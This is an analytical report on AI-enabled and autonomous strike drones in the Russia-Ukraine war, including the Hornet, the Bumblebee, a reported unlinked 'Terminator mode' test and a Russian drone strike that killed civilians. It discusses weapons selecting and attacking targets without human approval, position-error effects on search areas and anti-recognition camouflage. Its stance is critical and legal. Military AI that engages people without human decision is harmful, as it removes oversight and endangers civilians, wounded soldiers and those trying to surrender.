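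A stationary target in a town is a closer match to the parked aircraft. If an air-defence launcher parks for the night beside a block of flats, planners can know its position and type and launch from nearby. But a 20-metre miss that would only damage concrete on an airfield could hit someone's bedroom. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that a Russian drone with experimental autonomous targeting killed three people near a Zaporizhzhia petrol station in July 2026.

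The method carries over best to isolated military sites such as ammunition depots and radar stations. It is less suited to some other fixed sites that Ukraine attacks, such as refineries, where workers come and go with each shift and a route programmed the day before cannot account for who is there. The SBU's 2025 report lists oil and gas facilities among 190 sites the agency had hit deep behind the Russian front by mid-April of that year.

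## Bumblebee and Hornet drones that take over in a designated area

The Bumblebee is a small quadcopter from a business led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In its best-known strike, two people picked a warehouse as the target during the flight, and the drone finished the attack after losing contact with them. The software's task was easier because the target was stationary. The Hornet, a larger winged drone linked to the same business, attacks trucks on roads far behind the front. Ukraine's defence ministry says drones of this sort take control when they reach a designated square on the map. If nobody approves the target the software then picks, the square is one of the few limits left on the attack, and the drone must determine for itself whether it is inside.

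### The warehouse at Borysivka

In 2025, a surveillance drone spotted signs that a Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses at the edge of Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. According to the New York Times, a Ukrainian pilot tried twice to hit the site with ordinary explosive quadcopters, but Russian jammers stopped both. A pilot with the call sign Lipa then made a third attempt with a Bumblebee.

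Lipa pointed one of the drone's two cameras at the eastern side of a building. His navigator, Bober, checked the picture, then a digital map, and confirmed the target. Lipa flipped a switch and the drone dived by itself. It lost its signal on the way down but kept correcting its heading and speed, hit an outside wall and exploded. Another drone filmed the impact. Nobody could tell whether the strike had hurt any Russian soldiers, though Lipa expected the team to move.

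This account is better evidence than Sternenko's tank video because it names the crew by call sign and describes each step. But the drone may still have hit the warehouse simply by holding its course, since a warehouse is a big target. Three flights, two failures by ordinary drones and one success by a Bumblebee, are also too few to compare the two types.

The map check reduces the risk of hitting the wrong building, a safeguard that a pilot flying by sight may not have. But it can't show who is inside the target. If a villager had walked up to the wall after the signal dropped, Lipa could not have called the drone off. The account doesn't mention a timer or abort rule.

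By spring 2025, Bumblebees had made more than 1,000 combat flights, according to a manufacturer's pamphlet cited by The New York Times, and pilots reported thousands more after that. The pamphlet's figure is for flights, not hits. Supply has since grown a great deal. Ukraine has received tens of thousands of Bumblebee V1s, according to a source close to the manufacturer cited in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026), but the source did not say over what period they arrived.

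The New York Times obtained two technical intelligence reports by Russian engineers, one based on a damaged Bumblebee from the front. The engineers who examined it did not know whose drone it was. They judged its chips and motherboard comparable to those of the world's leading manufacturers, listed faults typical of a prototype, and predicted that its uses would "continue to expand". Their praise for the hardware is fairly credible because they had no reason to advertise an enemy weapon. However, it is little evidence of how well the drone attacks, and the Khartia Brigade's own technology captain considers such weapons less accurate than drones under skilled human control.

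### Swift Beat and Perennial Autonomy

Reports credit the Bumblebee and the Hornet to two different companies. Schmidt signed an agreement with Ukraine's defence minister in July 2025 as chief executive of Swift Beat, LLC, according to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025). Swift Beat agreed to supply Ukraine with hundreds of thousands of drones that year, at cost. Rozouvan, writing nine months later, names the US company Perennial Autonomy as the Bumblebee's maker.

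Sources also name two different makers for the Hornet. The newsletter Trench Art says Swift Beat builds it, while the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal, in *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), names Perennial Autonomy. LB.ua was still calling the Bumblebee a Swift Beat drone in October 2026, so the press did not simply replace one name with the other.

These are probably two names, or two companies, within one Schmidt venture, since two unrelated firms are unlikely to make the same two drones. None of these accounts describes the legal relationship, so it is unclear which company is responsible for the software.

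This would matter if a strike went wrong, because the case for the drone's safety rests partly on the maker's intentions. Rozouvan's source says the Bumblebee's software identifies targets, the operator chooses from them, and the company deliberately built the drone "to not be fully autonomous". LB.ua relays a March 2026 account by Khartia soldiers that the drone can work with or without a pilot. The two accounts would be consistent if "without" refers to the dive after the pilot has chosen a target, as at Borysivka.

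### The Hornet on the supply roads

The Hornet belongs to a class that Ukrainians call "middle strike". The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Middle-strike operations* defines the class as attack drones that fly tens to hundreds of kilometres, farther than FPVs but not as far as the drones used in long-range raids deep into Russia. Their targets include air defences, radars, warehouses, command posts and supply traffic.

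Euromaidan Press reports that crews launch the Hornet from a pneumatic catapult and that it costs an estimated $5,000 to $12,000. That is 11 to 27 times the price of the Vyriy FPV drone with a TFL-1 module. The Hornet attacks targets mainly along the road from Donetsk to Mariupol and along the R-280, a highway used by both soldiers and civilians that runs from Rostov-on-Don in Russia through Mariupol, Berdiansk and Melitopol to Crimea.

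An unnamed officer of the Azov Corps, a formation of Ukraine's National Guard, gives the fullest account of these hunts in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. The corps divides a road into sections and assigns one to each unit. Intelligence officers specify which types of vehicle and cargo matter most, and the units then send drones to their sections in "hunting mode". Mission planners may therefore choose a place and a type of target without knowing which truck will be there.

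The basic Hornet flies up to 50 kilometres. Azov's soldiers altered its engine and added Starlink terminals and other radio equipment that the officer would not name. They began flying the altered drones in combat in January or February 2026, and by the time of the interview the drones could reach 250 kilometres. The soldiers have done the same with another fixed-wing drone, the Darts.

With its longer range, a modified Hornet that loses its link after 150 kilometres can fly another 100, enough to reach anywhere in an area of about 31,000 square kilometres, the size of Belgium. Range therefore no longer puts a useful limit on where the drone can go, so any such limit has to come from its software or from the people who sent it.

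Satellite links also let pilots work in safety. Soldiers fly the Zozulia, a heavier Ukrainian drone, from a control room that can be anywhere in the country (Farrell, 2026, *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways*). While the connection works, the pilot can inspect a truck and decide to leave it alone.

Jamming is only one reason to add software. The Azov officer estimated that electronic warfare makes up roughly 10 percent of the effort to counter drones, with nets, interceptor drones and people with shotguns making up much of the rest. The officer also valued the software because it lets the corps launch several drones at once. But each drone needs its own decision, so if five drones find trucks at the same moment and one operator has 30 seconds to spare, the operator can spend only six seconds on each truck.

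### Whether a person still confirms the object

Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who is now an analyst with Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, describes the Hornet as a drone with a target lock. In an August 2026 report by 24 Kanal, citing Business Insider, he says the operator chooses the target and the drone needs the lock because its Starlink connection can drop during a steep dive or a sharp turn. In a dive, the connection probably drops because an antenna that faces the sky in level flight tilts towards the horizon.

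The drone would then fly without a pilot only briefly. If it dives for 10 seconds at a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour, it has to follow the truck for about 170 metres. As with Underdog, the software might start tracking a neighbouring vehicle instead, but a person will have seen and chosen the original truck moments earlier.

In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry described a more ambitious system, in which software takes control when a drone approaches its "designated grid" (RBC-Ukraine, *AI drones behind severing of key Crimea supply routes, says Defense Ministry*, 2026). The software then analyses the camera picture, recognises particular types of equipment, puts a lock marker on one and steers into a dive. The operator doesn't appear in this part of the description.

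English versions of the statement differ in ways that affect the answer. Konyk (2026) writes in *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* that the software locks on when it identifies "the designated equipment or structure", which suggests that a person has already named the object. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* adds that an operator flies the drone until it reaches the grid, where onboard navigation and targeting begin.

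The ministry's own Ukrainian wording, which the state news agency Ukrinform quotes at length in *ШІ проти ворожого тилу* (2026), supports neither addition. The ministry says that the algorithm has learned to tell apart the silhouettes of specific equipment, but not that anyone designates one piece of it. It also says that the software compares the ground with stored images continuously, not just at the end. The English versions use "grid" for *kvadrat*, which means a square, and the Ukrainian text doesn't give its size. Grid squares on many military maps are a kilometre across, but the ministry may have meant the word more loosely.

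The Ukrainian text suggests that the ministry had in mind stationary sites such as ammunition depots, command posts and radar stations, where jamming is often heaviest. It discusses these sites just before it describes the software taking over, and its example is an air-defence position where the software picks out the launcher or the radar. A person would already have chosen to attack that position, and the software would choose only which part of it to hit. If nobody approves the particular launcher, the machine still selects the target, but almost anything it could pick there would be military.

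The same method would be much more dangerous on a highway, where nobody has chosen a truck in advance and most of the traffic through the designated area may be civilian. The Azov officer confirmed that the software can recognise a type of target there and attack it without an operator, though the corps' policy is that an operator decides.

The officer described that policy in two ways, saying first that a person "usually" takes the final decision and later that the decision should be "exclusively" the operator's. The difference might only be imprecise wording in an interview. But the officer also said that the process could run without people "if necessary", and a commander might find it necessary, most obviously when a drone loses its link over a convoy.

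Video supports the account of normal practice. The German newspaper BILD analysed Azov's footage of strikes near Dobropillia, as summarised in benborges.xyz's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control*. The software draws green boxes around possible targets and purple boxes around those it has recognised. When the operator approves a target with the cursor, its box turns red. A Ukrainian source involved in using the drones confirmed that the footage was real. UNITED24 Media relays a similar BILD description of the Hornet, in which the operator is connected through Starlink.

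Like other combat video, these clips needed a working link, so they can't show what the same drone does when it finds a truck and gets no response from its operator.

George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War believes the Hornet can choose its target independently and recognise a truck without a connection to its pilot, as he told Modern Ghana in *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. He also said that the precise role of AI in the drone was unclear, so his statement is better evidence of what analysts think the drone can do than of how units configure it.

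The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* (August 2026) says that algorithms perform tasks up to "autonomous target engagement", but that a human operator makes the final decision on the target. The page covers more than 70 systems, and LB.ua's *Ukrainian Defence Forces use more than 70 AI and computer vision systems* (2026) reports the same number. A general statement about so many systems doesn't show how any one of them behaves after link loss.

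The accounts make it likely that an operator approves most Hornet strikes, and fairly clear that the drone could attack without approval. Operator approval is a policy, and it would hold under jamming only if the software refused to attack any object that nobody had approved before the link failed. Such a rule would make the Hornet much less useful on a jammed road, and nobody has said publicly whether the drone has it.

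The practical reasons for keeping an operator also weaken with distance from the front. Sergey Sumlenny, director of the European Resilience Initiative Center in Berlin, told BILD that Ukraine was not using fully automatic strikes because the front was too chaotic and drones might hit friendly equipment. A hundred kilometres behind the Russian lines, there is hardly any Ukrainian equipment to hit. There are far more civilians, but hitting them would not destroy Ukrainian equipment, so protecting them depends more on law and conscience. In *"Это вопрос времени"*, Shevchenko (2026) reports that Yurii Humenchuk, head of the arms maker Trident Group, calls full autonomy for these drones inevitable.

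### How a drone knows that it is inside its area

To find its search area, the drone needs to know its own position. The ministry says that more than 50 kilometres behind the front, Russian equipment often jams satellite navigation or feeds the receiver false positions. The drone therefore works out its position by looking at the ground.

Before launch, the crew loads satellite images of the route with known coordinates. During the flight, a camera films the ground below. The software uses the drone's height and heading to match the camera image to the scale and orientation of the satellite images. It then compares the camera image with different places on the stored map to find where the roads, rivers and field edges line up best. It uses that place as the drone's estimated position.

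Jammers can't interfere with this, because the drone isn't receiving anything. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports a warning by Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian radio expert, that Russia's long-range Geran drones now also navigate by stored pictures.

The drone also has to navigate when its camera view doesn't match the stored image, which may happen over a lake, under low cloud or above fresh snow. The software then estimates the drone's position from its speed and heading, and the error grows with distance. If the error is 2 percent of the distance flown, the figure used for a jammed drone in Operation Spiderweb, the estimate is off by 200 metres after 10 kilometres without a match.

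A false match can be worse than drift because the software treats it as a correct position. Much of southern Ukraine is large rectangular fields separated by rows of trees, and one farm crossroads may look very similar to another 2 kilometres away. Engineers can guard against this by rejecting any match that would mean the drone had just jumped 2 kilometres. This works if the drone's previous position estimate was accurate, but not if the estimate has been drifting for a long time.

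The ministry says that image matching gives a precise position by day and night. It doesn't publish a position error in metres for any drone, so outsiders can't judge how reliably a drone stays within its search area.

### What a 200-metre error does to the boundary

Suppose a commander allows a drone to attack within 500 metres of a road junction, an area of 0.79 square kilometres. If the drone's position estimate is wrong by 200 metres and it doesn't detect the error, it searches a circle of the same size centred 200 metres from the junction. On one side, it can then attack objects up to 700 metres from the junction.

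About a quarter of the area the drone searches lies outside the permitted circle. The commander can't know the direction of the error in advance, so anyone within 700 metres of the junction could be at risk. A circle of that radius covers 1.54 square kilometres, nearly twice the area the commander approved.

| Position error | Farthest point the drone may attack | Area that may be at risk | Compared with the approved area |
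|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 m | 0.79 sq km | The same |
| 50 m | 550 m | 0.95 sq km | 1.2 times |
| 200 m | 700 m | 1.54 sq km | 2 times |
| 500 m | 1,000 m | 3.14 sq km | 4 times |

The commander could allow for the error by drawing a smaller circle. With a radius of 300 metres, a drone whose position estimate is off by 200 metres still stays within 500 metres of the junction. But that circle has only 36 percent of the original area, so the drone would miss many of the trucks it was meant to find. The commander would also need to know the largest likely error, and a false match can cause an error larger than any reasonable margin.

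All this assumes that the limit applies to the target's position, but a simpler program might check only whether the drone is inside the circle. CSIS gives an average recognition range of 1 kilometre. At that range, a drone at the edge of a 500-metre circle could lock onto a truck 1,500 metres from the junction. With a 200-metre error, the truck could be 1,700 metres away, and the area at risk would be more than 11 times the approved area. To apply the limit to the truck, the software has to estimate the truck's position from the camera angle and the drone's height, which introduces further errors.

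The software also needs a rule for what to do when a drone locks onto a truck inside the circle and the truck drives out. Breaking off would keep attacks inside the circle, but most targets on a highway would escape. If the drone follows, the circle limits only where an attack may begin, as the 2,000-metre lock distance does for Underdog. The ministry and the Azov officer don't say which rule their drones use.

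Even if the boundary of a search area is perfectly accurate, the vehicles inside it change from minute to minute. If five vehicles a minute enter a section of road, a drone searching it will see 10 new arrivals in two minutes and 75 in 15 minutes. Suppose 70 of those 75 are civilian and the software mistakes 5 percent of civilian vehicles for military ones, the invented rate in the TFL-1 example. It will then wrongly mark three or four of them. A search area therefore needs a time limit, and no account of the Hornet describes one.

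### Decoys and striped trucks

The defence ministry says that software on mid-range drones can ignore dummy Russian equipment because its neural networks are trained to compare shape, surface texture and engine heat.

These cues can help, but each has a weakness. A cheap inflatable launcher may have the wrong proportions or too smooth a surface, but a careful copy does not. A dummy with no engine would lack an engine's heat, but a real launcher parked all night is cold too, and a small heater could warm a fake one. The drone also needs a thermal camera to see heat, and the only cameras Ukrinform lists on board are "optical cameras", though some models may carry both.

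The ministry gives no error rate for telling decoys from real equipment, but it says that Avengers Labs, its platform for training recognition software, detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment visible in the video that reaches one part of Ukraine's battlefield command system. A small computer on a fast-moving drone will probably not do much better than this software does on the ground, and telling real vehicles from good copies is harder than finding them.

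When a drone mistakes a dummy for a launcher, Ukraine loses the drone, but seldom is anyone hurt. The decoy filter does very little to protect civilians, because it checks whether a vehicle is real. A grocery truck has a real body, real tyres and a hot engine, so it would pass all of these tests. Its safety depends on the software recognising that it isn't military, or on a person looking at it.

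Russian soldiers have painted white patterns on their military trucks. Experts cited by Euromaidan Press say the aim is to confuse software that has learned what ordinary vehicles and camouflage look like. Photographs that The War Zone collected from social media show Ural and KAMAZ trucks with zebra stripes or leaf-like swirls over the usual dark green, including on the wheels and tyres.

The photographs show that the painted trucks exist, but not that the paint works. The Azov officer said that no Russian countermeasure was effective yet, but a Ukrainian officer has reason to say so. The officer also claimed that Russia was posting people with shotguns every 50 metres along critical roads. A 160-kilometre road would need 3,200 of them, so this is very unlikely to be true of more than a few stretches.

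The white stripes on trucks would make sense whether the software chooses the targets or only marks them for an operator. The paint makes a truck more obvious to a human, which suggests that it is meant to fool software. But if the software normally draws a box around each truck, a busy operator who is watching the boxes may miss a truck without one.

An operator who notices a striped truck can decide easily, because hardly anyone else paints vehicles that way. Ukrainian developers can also retrain the software on pictures of striped trucks, and the paint may then make the trucks easier to find. Until then, a drone searching without an operator might reject a striped truck, keep searching, and attack a farmer's vehicle that looks military enough.

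## The reported 2024 test in which anything in an area was a target

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described a battlefield test from about two years earlier. He said Ukrainian forces near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar had sent ten drones towards the Russian lines to find and attack whatever was there. Nobody could watch video from the drones or stop them. By his account, the drones selected their own targets and killed people, and little limited them except an assigned area, a programmed starting point and battery life. The account comes from one man, and Ukraine has not confirmed it.

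### What Kokhanovskyy described

Kokhanovskyy, who runs Aero Center, spoke to New Scientist at a Ukrainian embassy press event in London, according to SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control*. The magazine published his account on 10 June. The drones were quadcopters. dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* relays that they flew a programmed 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an onboard AI model searched for targets by itself. That works out at 18 to 30 kilometres an hour, which is slow for a strike drone.

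Kokhanovskyy said there was "no connection to the drone at all" in this mode, and no video, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and counted "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

The retellings differ on details. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* describes the drones as Kokhanovskyy's own. According to PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*, his present company took no part, though he has first-hand knowledge of the project. The second version is more likely, because people rewriting a story often drop such a qualification and seldom add one. It does not specify what he saw himself.

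The date is a little uncertain too. SOFX places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but the large Ukrainian counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russian troops were attacking Chasiv Yar. The counteroffensive may have been a local counterattack, or the test may have taken place more than two years ago.

### How good the evidence is

Kokhanovskyy has an interest in reporting a successful test. According to Small Wars Journal, he wants Ukraine to relax its reported ban on attacks of this kind and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step. Exaggeration seems a bigger risk than invention, because an embassy event is an odd place to make up an attack that embarrasses the embassy's own government.

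The technology is plausible because a drone that may attack anything can use simpler software than one that must distinguish a Russian truck from a farmer's truck.

The way the test was run is harder to believe. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, finds it strange in *Autonomous Lethal Drones / Autonóm, halálos drónok* that anyone would test a weapon without collecting data on how it performed. Sari also asks why the drones needed live explosives, since harmless ones could have shown just as well whether the software found its targets. Jamming might explain the missing video link, but not why no reconnaissance drone filmed from above, as one did when the Bumblebee hit the warehouse at Borysivka. Perhaps the unit cared more about killing Russian soldiers than about measuring the software, and the operation was not mainly a test.

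The later flights could show bodies and a wrecked truck in the area, but not what had caused the deaths and damage. Artillery, mines and piloted FPVs were killing soldiers on the same front, so an investigator would also need pictures from shortly before the attack. Drone fragments beside a body would suggest that a drone was responsible, but would not show whether a pilot was controlling it.

It is also unclear from the published accounts whether the software ever picked out a person. If the two soldiers were sitting in the truck, a drone may have recognised the truck and killed them by striking it. New Scientist had reported in 2023 that the Saker Scout attacked vehicles by itself, so the claim that something new happened near Chasiv Yar holds only if the software targeted the soldiers themselves.

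No one has accounted for all ten drones either. If three hit two soldiers and a truck separately, the other seven may have hit the same targets again, crashed, run out of power or exploded against something the later pilots didn't recognise as a target. Without knowing what was in the area beforehand, no one can check Kokhanovskyy's confident claim that everything there would be dead.

Three hits from ten drones would be a success rate of 30 percent, about what Jajcay's team managed with plain FPVs. That would be respectable only if jamming had made piloted attacks impossible. According to dev.ua, Kokhanovskyy says the project went no further because of existing restrictions. Tom's Hardware reports that one academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded instead that the attack must have shown the military value of keeping people involved. Both explanations could be true, since officers have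 little reason to fight a restriction on a weapon that doesn't work very well.

The evidence supports at most the conclusion that a test of this kind may well have happened. It does not establish that software chose and killed two particular people. The unit's flight records, the software's settings or video from before and after would be much stronger evidence, but nobody has published any of them.

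### What the crew decided and what it left to the software

If Kokhanovskyy's description is right, the people who launched the drones made one decision that covered everybody in the area. The newsletter writer craigssmith says in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that the human no longer decides whether to attack a particular person or vehicle, but instead permits the drone to attack anything it identifies inside a set area.

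| Question | Who answered it, on Kokhanovskyy's account |
|---|---|
| Where should the drones search? | The people who planned the flight |
| When may they begin to attack? | The same people, before launch |
| May they attack people and vehicles there? | The same people, for all of them at once |
| Which person or vehicle should a drone hit, and when? | The software |
| Is that person wounded, surrendering or a medic? | Nobody, unless the software could tell |

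The weapon in the reported test near Chasiv Yar fits the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) definition of an autonomous weapon, which is one that selects and engages targets by itself after someone activates it. The ICRC (2026) warns that armies are loosening the limits on where they use such weapons and what they use them against. The test apparently had no limit on the type of target.

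The drones can't have treated literally everything in the area as a target, or they would have attacked trees. The model must have separated targets from other objects somehow, perhaps by detecting people and vehicles, or anything warm or moving. But no account mentions a restricted target class, and targeting people and vehicles would still include every person in the area.

The area may also have been a weaker limit than it sounds. In AVBrief's fuller quotation, Kokhanovskyy spoke of whatever was "in this particular area", but none of the published accounts gives the area's size or indicates that the software would stop the drone from attacking targets outside it. A drone that starts searching at a certain point and then flies towards whatever it detects is not confined to an area. Even if the software enforced a boundary, position errors like those that affect the Hornet would make it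 less accurate.

The drones fly the first 3 to 5 kilometres, over Ukrainian positions, without searching for targets, mainly to protect the people who launch them. How safe this is depends on what triggers the search. If a timer does, a steady headwind of 3 metres a second could leave a drone 1.8 kilometres short after ten minutes, unless its autopilot corrects for the wind. If the search was meant to begin at 3 kilometres, the drone could start searching for people while still above the soldiers who launched it. If the drone's position triggers the search, jamming of satellite navigation is the greater worry.

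The flight instructor Roman Svitan, quoted in Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*, says the mode does not endanger friendly forces because it comes on far past the point of return, when the drone has too little energy left to fly back. Svitan did not witness the test, and he describes software that activates when a drone loses its link, whereas Kokhanovskyy described a planned switch. Svitan's claim also holds only if the crew uses most of the battery on the way out. With the 25-minute battery from the Underdog example, a drone flying at 30 kilometres an hour would have 7.5 kilometres of range left after flying 5 kilometres out, more than enough to return.

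No account mentions a lock timeout, and there was no override, since there was no link.

### The argument from areas without civilians

According to Sari, the international relations scholar Péter Marton has observed that long stretches of the front have practically no civilians left. This observation can support a serious argument that the attack was lawful.

The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and they generally allow attacks on enemy soldiers. If the crew has made sure before launch that only enemy soldiers are in the area, the software doesn't need to tell soldiers from civilians, and the crew has no civilian casualties to weigh against the military gain. Sari accepts this much, and adds that such drones would have less autonomy than the reporting suggests.

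Similarly, the false alarms in the TFL-1 example disappear on a road without civilian vehicles. Whether a weapon can discriminate depends partly on where an army uses it, just as a missile that is accurate by day may be much less accurate at night.

Artillery can also kill people without anyone making a decision about each individual. A gun crew shelling a trench can't see whether a man in it has put up his hands, and can't call back a shell. But a shell lands within a minute or so, on a place where someone had reason to expect a target. These drones set off ten minutes before they began searching, and then sought out people whom nobody on the Ukrainian side had necessarily seen.

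An area without civilians can still contain people it is illegal to attack. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is not under special protection. Sari objects that the crew could not have finished this before launch, because nobody had yet chosen the targets. The drone had to complete the verification, and if it couldn't recognise that a soldier was out of the fight, the attack broke the law.

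A wounded soldier who has stopped fighting is the clearest case. With ten drones searching the same ground, the attack could easily wound someone before another drone reaches him. The first drone might hit a truck and leave the driver lying beside it with a shattered leg. Two minutes later, a second drone with no link to the first might reach him as he lies motionless in the open. He would now be an easier target for a simple recognition model than he was before. A pilot watching the video could see that he was hurt, even if not how badly, and leave him alone.

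A medic may then run out to help him. Medics are also protected, but a red cross on a sleeve takes up only a few pixels in the camera image and may not be facing the drone. Units near the front may also move their wounded in ordinary trucks, which even a human pilot could mistake for supply vehicles. But a pilot who watches for half a minute may see men lifting a stretcher, and can hold off the strike.

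Surrender is a particular problem in this war because drones may be the only enemy a soldier meets. CSIS quotes a captured Russian who saw only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until he gave himself up. A soldier in that position has to surrender to a drone and hope that somebody is watching, but in Terminator mode nobody is. Soldiers on the ground can't tell which kind of drone they are facing, so once they know that some will strike them even if they surrender, they have less reason to try surrendering to any. That would hurt Ukraine, which wants Russian soldiers to give up.

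The law also forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Sari thinks using drones that can't recognise a surrender might break this rule even if nobody tried to surrender. Kokhanovskyy's statement that "Everything it sees will be killed" would not help the defence, but it is a drone maker's boast from two years later, not a commander's order. A court would want to know what the software could recognise and what the crew intended.

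Civilians who have stayed behind undermine the premise that anything in the area is a target. None of the accounts establishes who was still living there at the time. Near the front, some people refuse to leave, often because they are old or ill, and spend most of the day in a cellar. A reconnaissance crew could watch their homes for hours without seeing anyone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 soldiers and one such resident are in the area, and that ten drones each hit a different person at random. The resident has a 48 percent chance of being hit. The real odds could be worse, because soldiers train to hide from drones, while someone who has to fetch water must cross the yard. "Practically no civilians" is not a good enough description of an area for using a weapon that attacks everyone it finds, though it may be good enough for a map of the front.

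Damage to houses also counts, even if they are empty. Sari points out that the drones would have needed to weigh the damage to civilian property, or at least to detect the risk and not attack. This seems the least serious of his objections near Chasiv Yar, where a drone's small charge would add little to the existing destruction, but it would matter in a village that people hope to return to.

An area that was empty at launch may be occupied by the time the drones arrive. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 840 metres in the ten minutes of programmed flight. To rule out anyone reaching a search circle with a radius of 500 metres on foot, the crew would have to clear everything within 1,340 metres of its centre, an area about seven times as large as the circle. If the drones then search for another ten minutes, the area to clear grows to about 19 times the size of the circle. A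 car at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 8 kilometres before the search begins. Ukrainian soldiers could also walk into the area, especially if the test did take place during a counteroffensive.

Guidelines that lawyers wrote to help Ukrainian soldiers stay within the law treat an empty area as only one of several conditions for using autonomous drones. *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), a booklet from the humanitarian organisation Geneva Call, recommends them only where the level of civilian presence is known, continuous monitoring is possible and a person can step in if things change. The test as described could have met at most the first condition. The booklet also advises that a drone that loses communication should return, shut down or neutralise itself, which would have prevented this attack. The recommendations are not binding and appeared after the test,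 so they don't show that the crew broke an order.

The booklet calls for crews to keep video and flight logs for any later investigation. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that attacks without a link may leave neither, which makes violations harder to prove and easier to deny. Near Chasiv Yar, the only reported check was the later flight by piloted drones, whose cameras could show that a soldier was dead but not whether he had been holding a rifle or raising his hands.

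## The Russian Molniya strike on a Zaporizhzhia petrol station

No wreckage has been found from the test that Kokhanovskyy described, but Ukraine has plenty from Russian drones that reportedly select their own targets. Its investigators took apart one model, the V2U, in 2025. A year later they examined Molniya drones like the one that killed three people beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia city on 6 July 2026, and this time they say they could read the software. By their account, people chose the station, a civilian site, as the target area and left the software to choose what to hit there.

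### The V2U and its missing modem

Ukraine's military intelligence agency described the V2U drone in June 2025, when Russian forces were using it on the Sumy front in the north-east. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes the agency's claim that the drone can search for and select targets by itself. The wreckage contained a minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin, a small computing module from Nvidia. The drone had only one satellite navigation receiver, which suggested that it navigated mainly by other means, probably using stored photographs of the ground.

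It also had a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile carrier, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* explains that an operator could fly the drone manually over the mobile network. These early V2Us may have been able to pick targets themselves, but a person could have picked the target in any given strike.

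*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems, while those from October and November had no means of communication. Nobody could have steered the later drones after launch. The missing modem doesn't show that the software searched for a target, because a drone that flies to programmed coordinates and crashes there doesn't need one either.

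Bondar bases her account of the search partly on the drones' software, reportedly a version of YOLOv5, a widely used network for detecting objects in images, and partly on how the drones behaved in flight. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after encountering a crowd of vehicles and civilians, flew in a circle and then attacked together. Bondar takes this as a sign that the software selected the targets and that the drones made decisions as a group.

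The incident is weaker evidence than it sounds. A witness on the ground who sees drones circling can't tell what route someone had planned for them. It also happened before the June and July interceptions, while V2Us still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the drones. Bondar is more cautious about the idea that the drones recognise each other by marks painted on their wings, calling it an unconfirmed inference.

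V2U drones had already injured civilians in attacks on a market, according to Ukrainian press reports from September 2025. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, summarises the reports.

### The strike on 6 July

The Molniya is a much simpler aircraft, which volunteers first built in garages from foam and plywood. Bondar puts its original cost at about $300. The standard version can only follow an object that an operator has locked onto, and can't distinguish a tank from a tractor.

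In 2026 a different version appeared over Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that, according to Ukraine, Russia began testing autonomous drones there in May. On 1 July the radio expert Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, published pictures of a Molniya that had struck a site in Ukraine. It had a camera and a computer but no control antenna. The news site BlackSeaNews reports that he called this a bad sign and linked it to the V2U, which he believed Russia was using to train a neural network. He said that searching, navigating and striking would "soon" be fully autonomous, but he did not claim that this drone had found its own target.

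The fatal strike came five days later. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times investigation published on 24 August, Kramer (2026) describes a drone heading for a petrol station, crashing into a wall and exploding. The shrapnel killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who had tried to run away, and two men. The Insider names the men as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, and adds that the drone had failed to get round a building near the station.

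Ukrainian officers and drone experts told Kramer that people had programmed the drone to fly to that particular station. Once it was close, the software was to choose the exact object to hit, "most likely propane tanks".

They could only say "most likely" because the drone never got there. It isn't clear whether the software had picked an object before the crash. If the drone hit the wall while still finding its way, a navigation failure killed these three people, and a drone programmed to hit a fixed point at the station could have killed them the same way. If it had already locked onto a tank behind the building and was flying straight at it, the selection software helped cause the deaths.

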